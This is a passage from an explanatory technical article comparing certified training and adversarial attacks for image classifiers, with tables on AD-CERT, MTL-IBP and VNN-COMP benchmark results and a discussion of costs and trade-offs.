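| Interval bounds only | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

AD-CERT replaces the attack term of MTL-IBP with one that trains the network, called the student, to match a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. Using attacked images matters for robustness. When Melis and colleagues trained a student at 8/255 to match the teacher only on original images, without the interval term, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.52 per cent, compared with 42.48 per cent for the teacher.

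The newer methods help a great deal at small radii but very little at 8/255, where all four certify between 35 and 36 per cent. Differences of that size can come from the random start of training. Over three runs, AD-CERT averaged 35.78 per cent and MTL-IBP 35.05, a gap smaller than MTL-IBP's standard deviation of 0.90. SortNet, which has a fixed Lipschitz constant by design, has the best certified accuracy in the comparison at this radius, 40.39 per cent.

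The best weight for the interval term also depends on the radius. Melis and colleagues used 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. When they lowered the weight in steps on TinyImageNet, accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

### Two numbers for the same network

Melis and colleagues report all three accuracies for each student, along with two for its teacher.

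| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Teacher, unperturbed | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, unperturbed | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

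For the students, certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent, so a perfect attack or verifier could change these figures by at most 0.85 points. The widest gap is 3.31 points, at 2/255.

For the teachers, the certified accuracy is "approximately 0". This figure is based on the first ten images of each test set, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. If those ten were a random sample, the true share of certifiable images could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The teachers are clearly very hard to verify, but it is less clear that almost none of their images could be certified. Their true robust accuracy might be close to the AutoAttack figure or well below it.

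The two measures can also rank methods differently. Melis and colleagues trained a network with a rival method, CC-DIST, using the same teacher and settings as for AD-CERT. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-DIST reached 69.97 per cent accuracy under attack and 59.80 per cent certified accuracy. AD-CERT reached 68.38 and 65.20 per cent in this comparison. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and these ranges overlap, so the results do not show which network is more robust. AD-CERT is the better choice for a user who needs proofs, because its certified accuracy is higher.

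#### The 2026 benchmark networks

Konstantin Kaulen proposed the VNN-COMP benchmark Challenging Certified Training because verifying networks produced by certified training had become a bottleneck. He trained six image classifiers with current methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since every image that timed out might be robust.

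| Images, radius and network | Unperturbed | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
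| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but either network could be more robust. The wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent, and the standard network's is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. The wide network is harder to verify, with more than twice as many timeouts.

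At 8/255 the timeouts hardly matter. Even if every input that timed out were robust, the standard network's certified accuracy could not exceed 36.83 per cent. Faster verifiers will not raise certified accuracy much, so further progress at that radius has to come from training or different architectures.

### Where the gap comes from

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 74 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a record on RobustBench at the time. AD-CERT certifies 35.84 per cent at the same radius. The difference of 38 points can look like a measure of how much attacks overlook or how loose verification is. The results for the teacher and student suggest a different breakdown:

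| Step | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench record of 2024, under AutoAttack | About 74% | – |
| AD-CERT's teacher, under AutoAttack | 41.99% | About −32 points |
| AD-CERT's student, under AutoAttack | 36.69% | −5.30 points |
| AD-CERT's student, certified | 35.84% | −0.85 points |

The first drop compares two networks trained to resist attacks. The record network is far larger and trained partly on synthetic images, while the teacher has only seven layers. The next drop comes from training the same architecture for certification, which also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by almost 20 points. Only the last drop, of 0.85 points, can come from attacks that failed to find a counterexample or a verifier that failed to find a proof.

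The record network's true robust accuracy could be lower than 74 per cent. Nobody has a useful lower bound for it, so any part of that figure could be due to weak attacks. AutoAttack's close agreement with the verifier on the students is some reason to trust the attack, but those networks were trained to have tight bounds, which may also make them easier to attack.

When a network's certified accuracy is far below its accuracy under attack, further computation can help find the cause. If a stronger attack finds new counterexamples, the accuracy under attack was too high. If a longer time limit or a tighter relaxation yields new certificates, the verifier's limits had made the certified accuracy too low. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues add that a network trained to be tight under one relaxation may have a lower certified accuracy under another, so they recommend trying several verifiers on each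 image.

### Costs, and choosing between the two

Training for certification takes only slightly longer than adversarial training. If one ordinary training step takes time T and the attack uses M steps, adversarial training takes (M + 1)T per batch, and SABR and MTL-IBP take (M + 2)T. Interval training without an attack takes 2T.

Most of the extra computing time goes to certification, after training. On part of an A100 graphics processor, AD-CERT took about 7.4 hours to train for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 72.5 hours to certify. At 8/255, training took 4.4 hours and certification 9.9. Certification probably takes longer at the smaller radius because the interval term has so little weight there, leaving more work for branch and bound.

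These times already reflect several shortcuts. The program first discards the images that the network misclassifies, then runs AutoAttack, and tries to verify only the images on which the attack fails. It starts with interval bounds, moves on to CROWN and α-CROWN, and uses full branch and bound only if all of these fail. Even so, the 1,433 timeouts for the wide network in Kaulen's benchmark would take more than 16 days of computation if run one after another, without producing a verdict. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes running such experiments on a cluster with four H100 graphics processors per node.

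Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, list slower predictions, restrictions on the architecture and lower accuracy as reasons why few commercial services use certified methods. They expect developers to look for alternatives even as regulation begins to require evidence of robustness. They propose an attack for networks that can only be queried. It trains a copy of the network, attacks the copy, tests the result on the original, and repeats this in a shrinking region. They prove that, under assumptions about the copy, the attack finds a counterexample within a fixed number of rounds. Those assumptions must fail whenever the network is robust at the image, because then no counterexample exists.

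An attack is the better choice while a network is still changing. It takes little time, works on networks of any size, and returns an input that developers can inspect and train on. It is also the only practical option for large classifiers and for threats, such as stickers, that no one has described as a region a verifier can handle. In those cases, it makes sense to use AutoAttack with an attack designed for the defence, and to treat the resulting accuracy as an upper limit on robust accuracy.

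A certificate is worth the lost accuracy when one missed counterexample could do serious harm, when the system will stay in use long after today's attacks are out of date, or when an authority has to approve the system. Certification is most realistic for small networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu controllers, because they can be verified without giving up much accuracy. The choice is much harder for an image classifier at 8/255. The AD-CERT student misclassifies 46 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, against 26 per cent for its teacher, so a user would have to accept many more ordinary errors to get proofs on about a third of the images.
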